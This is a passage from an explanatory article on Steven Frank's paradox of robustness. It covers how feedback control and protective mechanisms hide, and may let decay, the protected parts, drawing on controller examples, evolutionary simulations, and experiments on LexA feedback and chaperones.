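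*Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) presents a newer method that corrects only the part of the estimate that the data can determine. This keeps the estimates from drifting, but any error in the other part remains.

### Frank's paradox of robustness

Good feedback also hides wear in the regulator's own parts. If the heater with A = −99Y loses a tenth of its power, the share of each disturbance that gets through rises only from 1.00 to 1.11 per cent. Someone who checked only the water temperature would have little reason to repair the heater.

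In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues that natural selection has the same effect on organisms. When a mechanism protects against failure, the performance of the parts it protects matters less, so selection on those parts weakens and they decay. For example, corrective lenses might worsen natural eyesight over many generations, even if people's corrected vision improved.

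Frank describes two ways that parts can decay. Harmful mutations can accumulate because selection removes them more slowly, or selection can favour parts that take fewer resources because better ones no longer bring enough benefit to justify the extra resources. Frank's *Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression* uses an average of n independent inputs to show how much worse the parts can become. If each input has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, so doubling the number of inputs allows each one to have twice the variance with no loss of overall precision.

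Frank (2019) simulated populations whose genes set the parameters of a controller in *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II*. The controllers had zero, one or two feedback loops. With more feedback, the populations accumulated more genetic variation in those parameters. Disease, defined as fitness more than 10 per cent below the best possible, became rarer but more heritable. Feedback corrected most chance disturbances, so the remaining failures were more often due to inherited faults.

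The parallel with the Weinbergs' paradox is only partial. In both, success weakens the signal that would lead to improvement. Mutations accumulate much as an adaptive controller's settings drift, because the changes have little effect on the outcome while they build up. But Frank expects the shift to parts that need fewer resources to matter more, and that shift doesn't depend on missing information. Selection is responding correctly to a changed trade-off between resources and performance. The remedies also differ, since a controller can restore its information with a small test signal, whereas an organism with decayed parts can't easily do without the protection. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, Frank suggests that the paradox might extend to other design processes, such as gradient descent, but the report describes this as speculative.

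Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because one would have to trace both how a protection arose and how the parts later decayed. The best case Frank could find comes from computer storage. Once engineers learned to spread data redundantly over many disks, losing one disk no longer meant losing data, and they switched to cheaper, less reliable disks.

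Experiments support parts of the argument. In *E. coli*, the protein LexA represses several genes, including its own, so a cell makes more LexA when the protein works badly. *Cooperativity of Negative Autoregulation Confers Increased Mutational Robustness* reports tests of damaged versions of LexA with and without this feedback. Without it, the most damaged versions worked barely better than having no LexA. Feedback partly restored their function, and stronger feedback restored more. *Negative feedback buffers effects of regulatory variants* describes similar buffering in yeast. These results show that feedback hides faults, but they do not show that the protected parts later decay.

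The evidence for decay comes mainly from chaperones, proteins that help others to fold. According to *In vivo client proteins of the chaperonin GroEL-GroES*, enzymes that evolved in bacteria with extra amounts of one chaperone came to depend on it and tended to clump. This shows that protection can lead to decay in the laboratory, but the pattern in nature is less clear. The same review reports that the proteins most dependent on this chaperone are the least conserved across species, as Frank's argument predicts. But *Interplay between Chaperones and Protein Disorder Promotes the Evolution of Protein Networks* cites studies in which proteins that rely on chaperones evolved unexpectedly slowly. Many of these proteins are abundant and interact with many others, so selection on them may stay strong despite protection.
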